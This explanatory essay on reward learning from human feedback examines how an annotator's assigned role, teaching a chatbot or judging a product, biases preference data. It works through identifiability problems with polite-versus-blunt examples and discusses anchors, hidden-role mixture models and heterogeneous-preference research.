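Researchers need a reason for the margin they choose. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. For people with back pain, researchers treat 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale as the smallest important difference, because that is where patients begin to say they feel "slightly better". Tetris researchers could similarly find how large a difference between two programs must be for players to notice it. Lakens also describes a replication in which the margin was the effect size that the original study had a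 33% chance of detecting. For the Tetris experiment, that is about 0.4 standard deviations, and a test with that margin needs 108 people per group.

The researchers should *register* the study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. The plan would name the main outcome, the margin, the learners and the rules for excluding people. When Knox and colleagues reanalysed only their successful trainers, they set the threshold at 10 lines because it fell in the gap between good and bad programs in their own data. That choice is sensible, but readers can't know what results other thresholds would have given. Testing two outcomes for each of two learners takes four tests, which raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 19% if the role has no effect and the tests are independent.

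### When the program knows the role

If the experiment finds that the role changes what the agent learns, designers could instruct people to answer as the algorithm assumes, or change the algorithm. Designers who have recorded each person's role can fit one reward function for everyone and a separate human model for each role.

A 2026 statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes models that give each annotator a separate rationality parameter (β in the standard human model) or make β depend on facts about the annotator, which could include their role. But a role may also push everyone towards the same answer, which β can't capture.

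Take the polite and blunt answers again. People who believe they are teaching a chatbot choose the polite one 70% of the time, and people who believe they are judging a finished product choose it 50% of the time. Let *d* be the true gap in reward, and let each role add a push *b*. With β = 1,

d + b(teaching) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and d + b(judging) = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

There are three unknowns and two equations. Each row of the table fits the data exactly.

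| True gap *d* | Push from teaching | Push from judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| −0.50 | 1.35 | 0.50 |

In the last row, people prefer the blunt answer. Recording the role shows that the two pushes differ by 0.85, but not which answer is better. A program that allowed only β to differ would still infer that people prefer politeness and that the judges were choosing at random, even if the third row were true.

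Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't be split uniquely into a goal and a way of pursuing it, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Inferring the goal therefore requires an added assumption about what people want.

An *anchor* is an assumption of this kind about particular cases. Suppose the designers have good reason to believe that in some pairs of answers, the polite one and the blunt one are equally good. If teachers choose the polite answer in 60% of these pairs, the push from teaching is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The true gap in the original pair is then 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, and the push from judging is −0.44. Judges should then choose the polite answer in 39% of the anchor pairs, which the designers can check. The method fails if the push is stronger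 in some conversations than in others, for example if teachers insist on politeness only when the user is upset.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses anchors for a related problem. Its reward model gives each answer an average reward and a spread, which represents disagreement. Doubling every average and spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine either. The paper therefore adds two labels for whether an answer clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its average must be 1 and its spread about 1. Adding these labels improved the reward models and the language models trained with them on four datasets. But the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so they would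 include any mistakes those systems make. If people in one of the two roles supplied the labels, the role could shift the anchor as well.

### When the program has to infer the role

If nobody recorded the roles, the program can treat them as hidden and average over them:

P(c | r) = Σ P(z) · P(c | r, z),

where the sum runs over the possible roles *z* and P(z) is the share of people in each. Jeon and colleagues use a similar sum when a person can choose between kinds of feedback, such as switching a robot off or correcting its path. In their version the probability of each kind depends on the reward, so the choice is itself evidence. A person who switches the robot off although she could have corrected it probably thinks that every available correction is bad.

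That reasoning doesn't apply to a role a company assigned, because the assignment isn't evidence of what the person wants. Jeon and colleagues simulated a similar mistake, in which people picked the kind of feedback at random but the robot assumed they had a reason for their choice. The robot's beliefs about the reward were badly wrong, and it performed poorly.

The example of the two answers is also harder to interpret when roles are hidden. With equal numbers of teachers and judges, the data show only that 60% of choices were polite. Having the same person answer the same question again helps very little, because two different people would disagree 48% of the time and one person would contradict herself 46% of the time. The program would need about 4,900 repeated answers to detect that difference reliably. Asking each person many different questions works better. Over 50 similar questions,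 a typical teacher chooses the polite answer 35 times and a typical judge 25 times.

In a toy example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers the preferences of two kinds of annotator without knowing who gave which answer. It does this by giving the program the correct model of how both kinds behave. Real people are harder to classify. In Milli and Dragan's analysis of the coloured tiles, sorting people by whichever model described them better would put about a fifth of them in the wrong role. Recorded roles can also mislead, because someone labelled a "teacher" may have ignored the instruction.

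A more serious problem is that the program can find two groups of people without identifying why they differ. If it is designed to detect a teaching role, it may classify people who really prefer polite answers as teachers and subtract their preference as if the instructions had caused it. Random assignment prevents this when the role is recorded, because both groups then have the same preferences on average. If people chose their own roles, even a complete record would not separate the effect of the role from the preferences of those who chose it.

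Mixing groups with different preferences can also change which answer wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally large groups who compare summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones win slightly more of the pooled comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that it's impossible to determine the average reward from anonymous comparisons, though pairing each comparison with just one more from the same person allows a partial correction.

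Companies know which instructions their paid annotators read, so they can easily record each annotator's role. They don't know whether a user who presses thumbs-up thinks of it as teaching. They could ask a random sample of users and use the answers to help fit the hidden-role model to everyone else, but asking might make the sampled users start to think of themselves as teachers.
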